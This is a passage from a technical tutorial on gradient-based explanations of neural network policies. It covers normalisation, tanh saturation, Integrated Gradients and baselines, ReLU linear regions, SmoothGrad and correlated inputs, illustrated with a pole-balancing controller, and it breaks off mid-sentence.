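instead of x. By the chain rule, ∂f/∂x̂ = σ·∂f/∂x. The gradient with respect to the number that the network receives is already multiplied by the spread. For the pole, that gradient is (0.4, 1.0), while the gradient with respect to the sensor readings is (8, 2). Two people could explain the same policy at the same moment and rank its inputs in opposite orders, both with correct derivatives.

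Whether a gradient is taken with respect to the raw observation or the normalised values may depend on where the programmer put the normalisation. According to *SimBa* (2024), which proposes a network design for reinforcement learning, widely used frameworks normalise in a wrapper around the environment. Backpropagation through the network then stops at the normalised values. SimBa's design puts the normalisation inside the network, so backpropagation continues to the raw observation.

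Running statistics also change during training. *SimBa* points out that, with a normalisation wrapper, the same observation can have different normalised values depending on when the agent collected it. The unit of the gradient changes too, so a derivative that doubles between two stages of training may only reflect a doubled σ. Fixed statistics avoid this. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, agents on tasks that include an inverted pendulum use a frozen mean and variance from a previously trained agent.

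Inputs that hardly vary cause a different problem. In *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018), a team that trained a simulated human body with muscles reports that the running standard deviation of some observations started close to zero. Dividing by it gave huge values that saturated the network, so the team normalised every observation by hand. A small σ also inflates the raw derivative, because ∂f/∂x is ∂f/∂x̂ divided by σ. The procedure in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* never divides by less than 0.000001, but that can still multiply the derivative by a million. An input that stays constant throughout training has a normalised value of zero, so training gets no signal for adjusting the first-layer weights on it. Its derivative can then be a random starting weight multiplied by a million, which can put the input at the top of the ranking.

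Many implementations also clip normalised values. *NASDAQ* (2026), a recent reinforcement learning method, limits them to a range from −O to O. Suppose the limit is 5, the mean is 0 and the pole rotates at 3 radians per second, which is six times its spread of 0.5. The network receives 5 instead of 6. Slightly faster rotation doesn't change this input, so the derivative of the score with respect to the sensor reading is exactly zero, although the rotation adds 2 × 2.5 = 5 to the score. The derivative with respect to the clipped value is 1.0.

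### Heatmaps scaled to their own maximum

Plotting routines usually rescale the map so that its largest value has the brightest colour. *SmoothGrad* first caps values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels would otherwise leave the rest of the picture dark. Rescaling makes a single map easier to look at but removes the gradient's overall size.

The pole has a lean of 0.1 at two different moments. When it is not rotating, the gradient of the force is (4.47, 1.12). When it is falling to the right at 1.5 radians per second, the gradient is (0.016, 0.004). Dividing each gradient by its largest component gives (1, 0.25) both times, so the maps look identical even though the force is about 280 times as sensitive in the first case. A map scaled this way shows which inputs matter more than others at one moment. To compare moments, or to tell whether the output responds to any input,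 a reader needs a shared scale or the maximum printed next to each map.

### Saturated actions

The second of those moments is an example of saturation. The score is 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 and the force is tanh(3.8) = 0.999, almost the maximum, so small changes in the score hardly affect it. But stopping the rotation would lower the force to 0.664, a drop of 0.335, whereas the first-order formula predicts a drop of only 1.5 × 0.004 = 0.006.

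The cause is the slope of tanh, which is 1 − u² at an output of u. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) gives the slope as 0.19 at an output of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. Policies for continuous control often produce outputs in this range. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) found that trained policies for several simulated robots consistently chose actions at the extremes. When a cart had to swing a pole up and then balance it, the actions were extreme during the swing and close to zero during balancing. If such a policy ends in a tanh, its gradients almost vanish during the swing and grow again once the pole is up, regardless of how much the inputs contribute to the action.

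Small gradients of this kind are not evidence of poor training either. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* tested whether the flat slope holds back soft actor-critic, a popular training algorithm, by adding a training term that bypasses the slope. The change was unnecessary on a cart whose best force is always full left or full right, because the ordinary algorithm already came within a few percent of a hand-calibrated controller.

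Differentiating the score instead of the force avoids the small gradients, just as differentiating a difference between logits instead of a probability does. But at this observation, raising the score barely changes the force.

### Gradients of exactly zero

ReLU units can make a gradient exactly zero. A single unit is enough to build the function from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat:

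f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The unit turns off at x = 1, which is why the derivative at x = 2 is 0.

The same thing can happen with every unit on, if two paths cancel. If the weight of −12 in the pole policy were −8, the two slopes of 8 and −8 would add up to 0 beyond a lean of 0.2 radians, and the score would stay at 1.6 however much further the pole leaned. The lean would still cause the push, but the score's derivative with respect to the lean would be 0, the same as for an input with no connection to the network.

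Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, make a similar case for language models and propose adding second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. When the gradient is zero at a point, the second derivatives can still show that a larger change would have an effect. This helps near the point, but not necessarily far from it. For the falling pole, the second-order term raises the predicted drop in force from 0.006 to 0.024, still a small fraction of the actual 0.335. In a network made only of ReLU units, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so they add nothing.

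### Integrated Gradients step by step

Gradients need not add up to the output. At the saturated observation, the derivatives of the force sum to 0.020, and that sum mixes units. Gradient × input has consistent units, but its terms sum to 0.1 × 0.016 + 1.5 × 0.004 = 0.008, less than 1% of the force. This sum equals the output for a linear function that is zero when all the inputs are zero, and differs from it to the extent that the function bends or has a constant term.

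*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* sets out a requirement that gradients fail: if an input differs from a baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. (The paper calls this "sensitivity", which is unfortunate, since a measure of sensitivity is exactly what violates it.) Integrated Gradients meets the requirement by using slopes from the whole way between the baseline x′ and the input x:

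IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average derivative along the line.

The results add up because of the chain rule. As α rises, f changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the derivative of f with respect to xᵢ. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′). In the ReLU example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

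For the falling pole, the baseline is an upright, motionless pole. Along the line, the score is 3.8α and the average slope of tanh is 0.999/3.8 = 0.263. The attribution is 0.1 × 8 × 0.263 = 0.210 for the lean and 1.5 × 2 × 0.263 = 0.789 for the rotation, which add up to 0.999.

Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* finds that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. It also recommends checking that the contributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. With the paper's formula, the total for the falling pole is 0.62 with 5 points, 0.90 with 20 and 0.98 with 100. The check takes almost no extra computation and shows that 5 and 20 points are too few here.

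Integrated Gradients also removes the dependence on units. A derivative per degree Celsius is 1.8 times the derivative per degree Fahrenheit, but the method multiplies it by the temperature difference between the input and the baseline, which is smaller in Celsius by the same factor. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022) uses this conversion as its example of how the attributions stay the same if the model, the input and the baseline all switch from one scale to the other.

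Integrated Gradients does not measure how the score responds to small changes in the input. At θ = 0.3, it attributes +1.2 of the score to the lean, even though leaning further lowers the score. A general proof also shows that complete methods can mislead about local behaviour.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) relates the two kinds of measure for any attribution method that is complete, gives zero to inputs with no effect, and attributes a sum of functions by adding their separate attributions. For a smooth function, the attribution to an input equals the gradient times the input's change from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on the curvature. When the function is nearly linear, the remainder is small and all these methods give nearly the same result. For the falling pole, the gradient term is only 0.008 of the total 0.999, and the remainder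 is 0.991.

### The choice of baseline

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used two networks that recognise handwritten digits to show how much the baseline matters. The first took pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate, so the two networks had the same weights, outputs and gradients. Gradient × input still gave different maps. White strokes had the value 1 in the first network and 0 in the second, so they got no attribution in the second.

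Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros failed in the same way, because zero represented black in one network and white in the other. When the baseline was instead the number that represented black in each network, the two maps agreed. Kindermans and colleagues then added a fixed checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant, again with compensating constants that left the predictions unchanged. The checkerboard showed up in the maps for every Integrated Gradients baseline they tried.

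Normalising observations is a shift of this kind. Multiplying the gradient with respect to x̂ by x̂ gives (x − μ)·∂f/∂x, so "gradient × input" on a normalised policy measures contributions relative to the average observation. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also uses the average observation as its reference. This reference is a by-product of normalisation rather than a deliberate choice. It may be sensible for a pole, but in a game, anything that looks the same in every frame will get a contribution of zero.

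*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* advises a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. Policies don't always have such a baseline. The action probabilities add up to 1 for every observation, so no baseline can make them all small. A black frame may also look unlike any frame of the game, and it gives black objects no contribution because their pixels are the same in the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common baselines, including the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred version of the image. Xu (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, describes an earlier response to the problem, averaging the results for a black and a white baseline, and proposes a method that needs no baseline setting. Such a method still has to compare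 the input with something, and Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

Even an agreed baseline does not settle how to divide the output. For the falling pole, the lean alone would produce a force of 0.664 and the rotation alone 0.995. Together they produce 0.999, so most of their effects overlap, and somebody has to decide how to share the overlap. Integrated Gradients shares it by moving both inputs from the baseline at the same relative pace. The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, changes one input at a time and averages over every possible order. These are the results for the force, next to the simpler measures:

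| Measure at θ = 0.1, ω = 1.5 | Lean | Rotation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Drop in force if this input alone becomes 0 | 0.004 | 0.335 | 0.339 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.210 | 0.789 | 0.999 |
| Shapley method, baseline (0, 0) | 0.334 | 0.665 | 0.999 |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averages over several paths can do so too, and the paper notes that preferring one to the other seems somewhat subjective. The straight line is also more practical for a network with thousands of inputs, because the Shapley method has far too many input orders to go through.

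The output can also saturate along the line from the baseline. The force on the falling pole reaches nine-tenths of its final value within the first 39% of the way. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) observe that in image classifiers the gradients from the flat part of the line are noisy, and that Integrated Gradients weights them as heavily as the rest. Their method multiplies each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point on the line. The resulting maps look cleaner and did better in tests that insert or delete pixels. However, the formula no longer guarantees that the contributions add up to the change in output, although Walker and colleagues list this property, completeness, among those of their method. For the falling pole, the contributions add up to 2.53, but the force is 0.999.

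## How far from the input the gradient holds

The first-order formula is accurate for small changes, but what counts as small depends on the network. If the network computes a smooth function, the error grows steadily with the size of the change. If it is made of ReLU units, the formula is exact for changes up to a certain size, beyond which the gradient can be badly wrong, even in sign.

### Error from curvature

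For a smooth function, the error has an upper limit:

|f(x + d) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·d| ≤ ½·M·‖d‖²

Here ‖d‖ is the length of the change, and M is the largest curvature (absolute second derivative in any direction) anywhere between x and x + d. Because the length is squared, doubling a small change roughly quadruples the error. For the pole at θ = 0.1 and ω = 0, the gradient predicts that tilting it 0.01 radians further raises the force by 0.0447. The actual rise is 0.0424, so the error is 0.0023. For a change of 0.02 radians, the error is 0.0092.

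The limit is hard to use on a large network because it requires knowing M, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that exact constants of this kind are intractable to compute for deep networks. Running the network on a changed input is a much easier way to test that particular change.

### Linear regions

As long as the same ReLU units stay on, the whole network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so it is linear apart from a constant. The set of inputs with one particular pattern of active units is a linear region. In region r the network computes f(x) = W_r·x + b_r, and Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, obtain W_r by multiplying the weight matrices after removing the inactive units. For a network with L hidden layers this is

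W_r = W_{L+1} · D_L · W_L · … · D_1 · W_1

where W_k is the weight matrix of layer k and D_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit in that layer and a 0 for every inactive one. If the network has one output, W_r is a single row of numbers, and that row is the gradient. It is the same at every point in the region, so the first-order formula has no error there.

The pole policy's score has one ReLU unit and therefore two regions:

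z = 8θ + 2ω for leans below 0.2

z = −4θ + 2ω + 2.4 for leans above 0.2

The two formulas give the same score at a lean of 0.2 radians, but the gradient jumps there from (8, 2) to (−4, 2). Suppose the lean increases from 0.19 to 0.24 while the angular velocity stays the same. The gradient at 0.19 is correct, but it holds only until the lean reaches 0.2, a fifth of the way. Extrapolating from it over the whole change gives a rise of 8 × 0.05 = 0.40. The score actually rises by 0.08 up to 0.2 and then falls by 0.16, for a net fall of 0.08.

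Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show that every linear region is a convex polyhedron, so a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. That gives a simple check for any proposed change: run the network before and after, and compare which units are on. If the patterns match, the first-order formula was exact for the whole step. (The check applies to outputs without a final tanh or softmax, such as the score z. The force u = tanh(z) also has the error from curvature.)

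Many recent networks have no sharp edges between regions because they use smooth units such as GELU and SiLU, which *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes as the norm in modern designs. These units look much like a ReLU with a rounded corner, so the edge of a region becomes a narrow band of high curvature. A gradient taken on one side of that band can still be wrong on the other side.

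### Distance to the nearest edge

Let s_j be the sum that unit j receives before its ReLU. The unit switches where s_j = 0. Inside a region s_j is itself a linear function of the input, so the distance to that point is the size of s_j divided by its slope. The nearest edge is the smallest of these distances:

distance = min over all units j of |s_j| / ‖∇s_j‖

Lee and colleagues derive this formula, as do Hanin and Rolnick (2019) in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*. At θ = 0.19, the pole policy's only unit has s = −0.01 and a slope of 1 in θ, so the edge is 0.01 radians away.

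When inputs have different units, a single distance mixes them, for example by adding radians to radians per second. A ranking of raw derivatives has the same weakness. For a known change d, it is better to compute −s_j / (∇s_j·d) for each unit and take the smallest positive result. This is the fraction of the change that can be made before reaching the first edge. For the step from 0.19 to 0.24, the fraction is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

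In trained image classifiers, the edges are very close to the input. Lee and colleagues measured them in a four-layer network that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The median distance from a test image to the nearest edge was 0.0006. The median smallest change to a single pixel that reached an edge was 0.0053. If black is 0 and white is 1, a change of 0.0053 is a little more than one of the 255 steps of grey. Each of the 10,000 test images was in a different region. Adding a training term that pushes the edges away from the data raised the median distance to 0.0092 without loss of accuracy.

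Hanin and Rolnick trained several fully connected networks on the same kind of digits and found that the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of units. For 200 units that is 0.002 to 0.0075. They also counted the edges along straight lines through the input space and found roughly one per unit, far fewer than the exponential number possible in theory.

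The gradient is guaranteed to be exact only within these distances, but it may remain a good approximation well beyond them. When one unit switches, the gradient changes by that unit's slope times the output's sensitivity to the unit. In the pole policy this change is (1, 0) × (−12), which is larger than the original slope, but in a network with thousands of units one switch may hardly matter. Counting edges therefore doesn't show how fast gradients change over distances of practical interest, which later experiments measure.

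### Edges along an agent's path

The main measurement of linear regions in trained policies comes from Cohan and colleagues. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train simulated bodies to move in the HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer tasks. They trained 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 units in one to four hidden layers, using five random seeds for each.

To count regions, they labelled each unit 1 if it was on and 0 if it was off, so the string of labels identifies the region. They joined the successive observations of an episode with straight lines and worked through the network layer by layer to find the exact points where a unit switches, so the count includes regions that the agent skips over between two observations. They recorded the number of crossings, the number of different regions, and the crossings per unit of path length and per neuron.

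Small regions allow finer control, but training only modestly concentrated them in the situations the agent meets most often. Along a fixed path taken from the finished policy, the number of region edges crossed rose by about 50% during training. Paths produced by random actions had edge densities in the same range. Along the agent's own current path, the density fell because the agent learned to cover more ground in each episode. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a gradient to hold further, or less far, in situations the agent meets often, at least judging by the number of edges.

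The gradual rise also appeared in networks that estimate value and in a lunar landing task without a repeating gait. Results with another algorithm, soft actor-critic, differed early in training but were similar later. Policies trained to imitate finished PPO policies on HalfCheetah had far fewer crossings and showed no general increase. Cohan and colleagues name two possible causes, the imitation training and the different distribution of the imitators' initial random weights, which strongly affect the regions. They did not separate the two, so the result does not establish that imitation itself makes a policy's explanations reach further.

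*AffineLens* (2026), in its overview of how regions develop, cites the study behind these figures as the one on reinforcement learning for continuous control. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, also cite it and remark that without special training the regions are usually too fine-grained to serve as manageable pieces of a policy. For networks outside reinforcement learning, *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports evidence that the number of regions near the training data drops sharply late in training, while robustness to adversarial changes improves. Whether very long training does the same to policies is an open question, since the PPO runs stopped at two million time steps.

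### The gradient as a feedback gain

Control engineers have long worked with the same derivative under another name. A linear controller computes its action as

u = −K·x

where x is the deviation from a target state and K is a matrix of feedback gains. Each gain sets how strongly the controller responds to one deviation. The derivative of u with respect to x is −K for every x, so for a linear controller the local explanation is also the global one, and the first-order formula is exact for a change of any size.

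For a neural policy with a continuous action, the gradient is the gain at one observation. Near θ = 0.1 and ω = 0, the pole policy behaves like the linear controller

u ≈ 0.664 + 4.47·(θ − 0.1) + 1.12·ω

An engineer who has a model of the cart can use these two gradient values to work out whether small disturbances around a target state die out. The conclusion holds only near that state.

*Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) turns this into a design rule. Its networks have a derivative of exactly −K at the goal state, where K comes from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for finding the best gains for a linear system. Small deviations from the goal therefore die out even if the network is poorly trained. Because the gradient at the goal is correct regardless of training, it is no evidence that the network behaves well elsewhere.

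The number of gains needed to describe a policy varies widely. Rodriguez-Gil (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, studies a controller with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units that have no constant terms. Every unit switches at x = 0, so however many units the policy has, it has only two gains, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and two gradients would explain it completely. At the other extreme, a cart that has to swing a hanging pole up and then balance it needs different responses at different stages. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) trains a ReLU network with one hidden layer for this task. It contrasts such piecewise linear policies with controllers that rely on one local linear model and are well suited to balancing near a single point.

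*Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) describes a walking policy as a patchwork of local laws, δu = −K·δx, where δ marks a small deviation from a demonstrated state and K contains the gains. It argues that different patches can be nearly independent because they can use largely separate sets of weights. Neighbouring patches normally differ in only one active unit, so the independence must apply mostly to patches further apart. If it holds there, the gains in one posture reveal little about the gains in another.

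### From one time step to the next

If the controller acts 20 times per second, a pole that leans at 0.19 radians and falls to the right at 1 radian per second will lean at about 0.24 radians by the next time step. More lean raises the score at 0.19 but lowers it at 0.24, so an explanation of the first action is wrong for the next one, even though the two observations are similar.

Xie and colleagues provide some evidence on how long a gain stays usable. They trained simulated humans to imitate recorded movements with a network that receives only the reference pose for the present moment and outputs a gain matrix K_t and a constant vector k_t. The action is

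a_t = K_t·s_t + k_t + the reference joint angles

where s_t is the actual state of the body. At any one moment the action is exactly linear in the state, yet the policies could walk, do backflips and vault over obstacles. During training the network produced a new K_t 30 times per second. The walking policy still worked when the matrix changed only 10 times per second, but policies for the other motions failed at anything below 30. So for a backflip, even a gain that is exact for every state of the body is out of date within about a thirtieth of a second. (The failure may come partly from holding k_t fixed, since the two are updated together.)

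Inputs far apart in time can also have the same gradient. HalfCheetah's gait repeats, and Cohan and colleagues found that trained agents keep returning to regions they have already visited. Each time an agent returns to a region, its ReLU outputs have the same gradients as before. Comparing which units are active therefore shows whether an explanation carries over from one step to another, whereas closeness in time is a poor guide.

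The simplest approach is usually to compute a new gradient at every step. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation*, timed this on a simulated car that received a new camera image every 0.05 seconds. A gradient map took 0.002 seconds to compute. A map made by blurring one part of the image after another took 0.97 seconds, by which time about 19 new images had arrived, and its bright patches trailed behind the vehicles they belonged to.

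Recorded play is also enough to test each gradient. The gradient at one step, multiplied by the change in the observation by the next step, gives a predicted change in the output, which can be compared with the actual change. If the two differ greatly, the gradient did not hold over that distance. A match is weaker evidence, because it covers only the one direction in which the observation changed.

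### Why gradient maps look noisy

Gradient maps of deep networks often have bright specks scattered over areas that seem irrelevant, partly because the gradient can change greatly between inputs that look the same. *SmoothGrad* gives an example from an image classifier. Along a short line between two images that a person cannot tell apart, the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuate strongly, even though the network classifies every image on the line correctly.

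*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) shows that the gradient can change more abruptly between nearby inputs in deeper networks. The researchers took randomly initialised ReLU networks with one input and one output, and plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from point to point. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

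A gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and only paths whose units are all on contribute to it. Suppose each of two inputs turns on half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both. A unit that is on for the first input then has a one-in-two chance of being on for the second, so a path through L layers that is active for the first input is also active for the second with probability 1/2^L. When the weights are random, paths that the two inputs don't share contribute nothing to the correlation between the two gradients, so that correlation is 1/2^L. It is 0.06 for four layers and practically zero for 24. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline considerably.

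This analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Successive frames of a game probably share far more active units than the calculation assumes. Policies also tend to be shallow (those Xing and colleagues trained have four hidden layers), so shattering probably only partly explains their noisy maps.

A noisy map may also accurately reflect an erratic policy. Xie and colleagues found that ordinary training tends to produce policies that are too sensitive to slight changes in the state, which makes the simulated body jitter. In a table tennis drill, 27.1% of the energy in the control signal was at frequencies above 10 Hz, which they consider unnatural for a human. Penalizing the size of the action's derivatives cut this to 5.6% for an ordinary network and 1.3% for the network that outputs gain matrices. The large gradients here were a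 fault in the policy's behaviour, and a method that hid them from an engineer would have been harmful.

### SmoothGrad changes the question

As a formula, the *SmoothGrad* average over n noisy copies of the input is

SG(x) = (1/n)·Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is a fresh sample of normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. For photographs, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. Beylier and colleagues used 20 samples with σ = 0.1 to explain the activations of an internal layer, rather than an action, in game-playing agents.

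With enough samples, the average is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's average output over noisy copies of the input. Take the pole at θ = 0.19 and add noise with σ = 0.05 radians to the lean. The noisy lean exceeds 0.2 in 42% of samples, so the average slope of the score is 0.58 × 8 + 0.42 × (−4) ≈ 2.95. The score does not have this slope at any state. For the step to 0.24, a slope of 2.95 predicts a rise of 0.15, but the score actually falls by 0.08. The prediction is closer than the vanilla gradient's 0.40 but still has the wrong sign. The average slope also depends on σ, and would be 6.1 with σ = 0.01 radians. Some maps average absolute values instead, which would give 6.3 for the wider noise, and that is not the slope of the averaged function.

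Sometimes the slope of the averaged function is what an engineer cares about. If the robot's sensor has an error of 0.05 radians, the averaged function gives the average score at a given true lean, and its slope describes how the robot responds in practice. For an image there is rarely such a reason to prefer one σ, and people tend to choose whichever gives a clear picture. *SmoothGrad* relied on visual inspection of the maps and left open whether the specks are meaningless fluctuations or accurately mark pixels that matter to the network's output.

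Smoothing also has drawbacks. Noise can push pixels outside the range that images can have, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that these samples add further noise, accounting for as much as 12.6% in a simple experiment. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that methods such as Grad-CAM get smoother maps by explaining a surrogate instead of the original network, which makes the explanations less faithful.

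### Training a policy to have cleaner gradients

Xing and colleagues left the gradient as it is and changed the policy. They started with a trained policy, the teacher, and made maps of it by blurring small areas of the image and recording how much the action probabilities changed. Then they trained a new network, the student, with two goals:

loss = average over inputs i of [Pᵢ ≤ 0.1]·Gᵢ + α·KL(teacher, student)

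Pᵢ is the teacher's score for input i in the blurring map and Gᵢ is the student's score in the gradient map, both scaled so that the largest score is 1. The square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, which penalizes the student for gradients on inputs whose blurring hardly affected the teacher. The KL term measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's, and α sets its weight.

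In one task a red agent had to fetch a green object in a small grid room. The researchers assumed that the agent and the green object were important and the empty tiles unimportant. Using a set of 10,000 states, they calculated the average amount of saliency per map that fell on each:

| Map | On important objects | On empty tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient of the teacher | 56.0 | 278.1 |
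| Blurring map of the teacher | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Vanilla gradient of the student | 72.5 | 0.0 |

The student performed about as well as the teacher in this task, in the game Breakout and in simulated driving. The training penalised gradients on inputs like empty tiles, so the student's perfect score on them is less impressive. The student's results show that a policy can do the task without responding to small changes in those tiles, but not that the teacher did it this way.

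The choice of scalar also matters here. The gradient map uses the sum over actions of π(a)·∇π(a), which is half the gradient of Σπ(a)², a measure of how concentrated the probabilities are. The map therefore shows which input changes would make the policy more or less decisive. With two equally likely actions, this gradient is zero with respect to every input, even if a small change would make one action more likely than the other.

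### Policies that act alike and have different maps

The teacher and student behave similarly, but one has gradients all over the empty tiles and the other has none. Both maps can be correct, because two policies can have the same outputs on every observation that occurs in play and still have different slopes in any direction in which those observations never vary. Task performance doesn't determine these slopes, and training can produce either pattern. A gradient map therefore doesn't summarize what an agent does, and you can't work out the map by watching the agent play.

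The differences can still matter. Xing and colleagues attacked the policies with four methods that make small, deliberately harmful changes to the input, and the student resisted all four much better than the teacher. A student trained only to copy the teacher's actions was just slightly more robust, so most of the improvement came from the penalty on gradients. This suggests that the teacher's untidy map showed a real weakness. But the attacks follow gradients, so part of the improvement might come from gradients that mislead the attacker.

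An engineer who deploys the student can use its cleaner map, since it describes the running policy. Using that map to explain the teacher's past decisions would be a mistake, because it leaves out the sensitivity to empty tiles that the new training removed.

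## Inputs that cannot change one at a time

The pole policy receives the lean and the angular velocity as two separate numbers. A partial derivative measures the effect of changing one while holding the other fixed, and a real pole could lean slightly further while rotating as fast as before. Most policies have inputs that cannot change independently. When the ball in Breakout moves, pixels at its front edge brighten and pixels at its back edge darken, and every frame stays in the stack for several time steps. The game never draws a frame in which one pixel alone is 1% brighter, so the derivative for that pixel, though correct, describes a change that does not occur in play.

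### From the state of the world to the inputs

Write g for a state variable, such as the height of the ball, and F for whatever turns the state into an observation, such as a camera or the game's graphics. The observation is o = F(g) and the output is f(F(g)). If g rises by a small amount dg, each input oᵢ changes by (∂oᵢ/∂g)·dg. Putting these changes into the first-order formula and dividing by dg gives

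df/dg = Σᵢ (∂f/∂oᵢ)·(∂oᵢ/∂g)

The first factor in each term depends on the network and the second on the world. An input gradient contains only the first.

### An angle as sine and cosine

An angle in degrees jumps from 359 to 0 after a full turn, so engineers often give a policy the sine and cosine instead. Suppose θ is now the angle of a robot's joint and one output of the policy is

f = 8 sin θ + 5 cos θ

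The two inputs are s = sin θ and c = cos θ, and the gradient is (8, 5) at every angle. The cosine looks more than half as important as the sine. But as the joint turns, the sine changes at the rate cos θ and the cosine at the rate −sin θ, so

df/dθ = 8 cos θ − 5 sin θ

At θ = 0.1 the output's sensitivity to the angle is 7.96 − 0.50 = 7.46. The cosine input contributes only −0.50 of this, although its gradient is 5. At θ = 1.5 the sensitivity is 0.57 − 4.99 = −4.42, so turning the joint further lowers the output. Because f is exactly linear in its inputs, the input gradient is the same at both angles, and checking the range over which it stays accurate would not reveal the reversal.

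The two inputs always satisfy s² + c² = 1, so they lie on a circle. Raising the cosine by 0.01 while the sine stays fixed gives a point off the circle, which matches no angle. At θ = 0.1, the gradient (8, 5) splits into a part along the circle, of length 7.46, and a part pointing straight outwards, of length 5.77. Only the first part is relevant to turning the joint. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) makes the same split for networks whose output is a point on a circle, and discards the outward part because it cannot change the predicted angle. This made practically no difference in a test that deleted pixels from 767 images, with a score of 6.166 against 6.164 for the best standard attribution. Removing the outward part doesn't always change the ranking of the pixels much.

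Contributions have the same problem. Gradient × input attributes 4.98 of the 5.77 output to the cosine, but it uses a baseline where the sine and cosine are both zero, which no angle produces. With a joint at θ = 0 as the baseline, the cosine contributes −0.025.

### Two frames and a velocity

Let x_t be the ball's position in the newest frame and x_{t−1} its position in the frame before, and suppose a policy computes

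f = k(x_t − x_{t−1})

Its gradient is +k for the new position and −k for the old one. It would be easy to conclude that the policy responds to where the ball is and, in the opposite direction, to where it was. To see what it responds to in the game, write p for the present position and v for the velocity per frame, so that x_t = p and x_{t−1} = p − v. The chain rule gives

df/dp = k·1 + (−k)·1 = 0

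df/dv = k·0 + (−k)·(−1) = k

A policy that computes k(x_t − x_{t−1}), where x_t is the ball's position in frame t, responds to the ball's velocity and ignores its position. Its gradients are +k for the current frame and −k for the previous one, so summing them into a single map cancels them and makes the ball seem irrelevant. Summing their absolute values gives 2k, but the same sum is also 2k for a policy that computes k(x_t + x_{t−1}), which responds to position. A separate signed map for each frame distinguishes the two policies.

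Rosynski and colleagues saw a pattern like this in an agent that played Breakout from four frames. With guided backpropagation, the newest frame had the most positive gradients and the oldest had the most negative ones. They warn that these would cancel out if averaged over the frames. A policy that compares frames could produce this pattern, but they suggest that it could also arise because training corrected only the chosen action's error. Their other agents did not show the pattern.

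An output's sensitivity to a state variable such as velocity also depends on what else is held constant, so anyone who reports it has to say what that was. For an output a·x_t + b·x_{t−1}, the sensitivity to the velocity x_t − x_{t−1} is −b if the present position is held fixed, but a if the previous position is. The two are equal only when a = −b, as in the example.

### Differentiating through the graphics

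For an image, the second factor in the chain rule is the rate at which each pixel changes with the state, so computing it requires differentiating the program that draws the image. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) did this in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* to find changes in lighting and shape that fool an image classifier. They objected to the usual attacks, which change pixels directly, because nothing in the real world could cause those changes.

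Beresna and Fiume (2026), in *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport*, use the same rule for explanation. If I is a rendered image, g a property of the scene and M any number computed from the image, then

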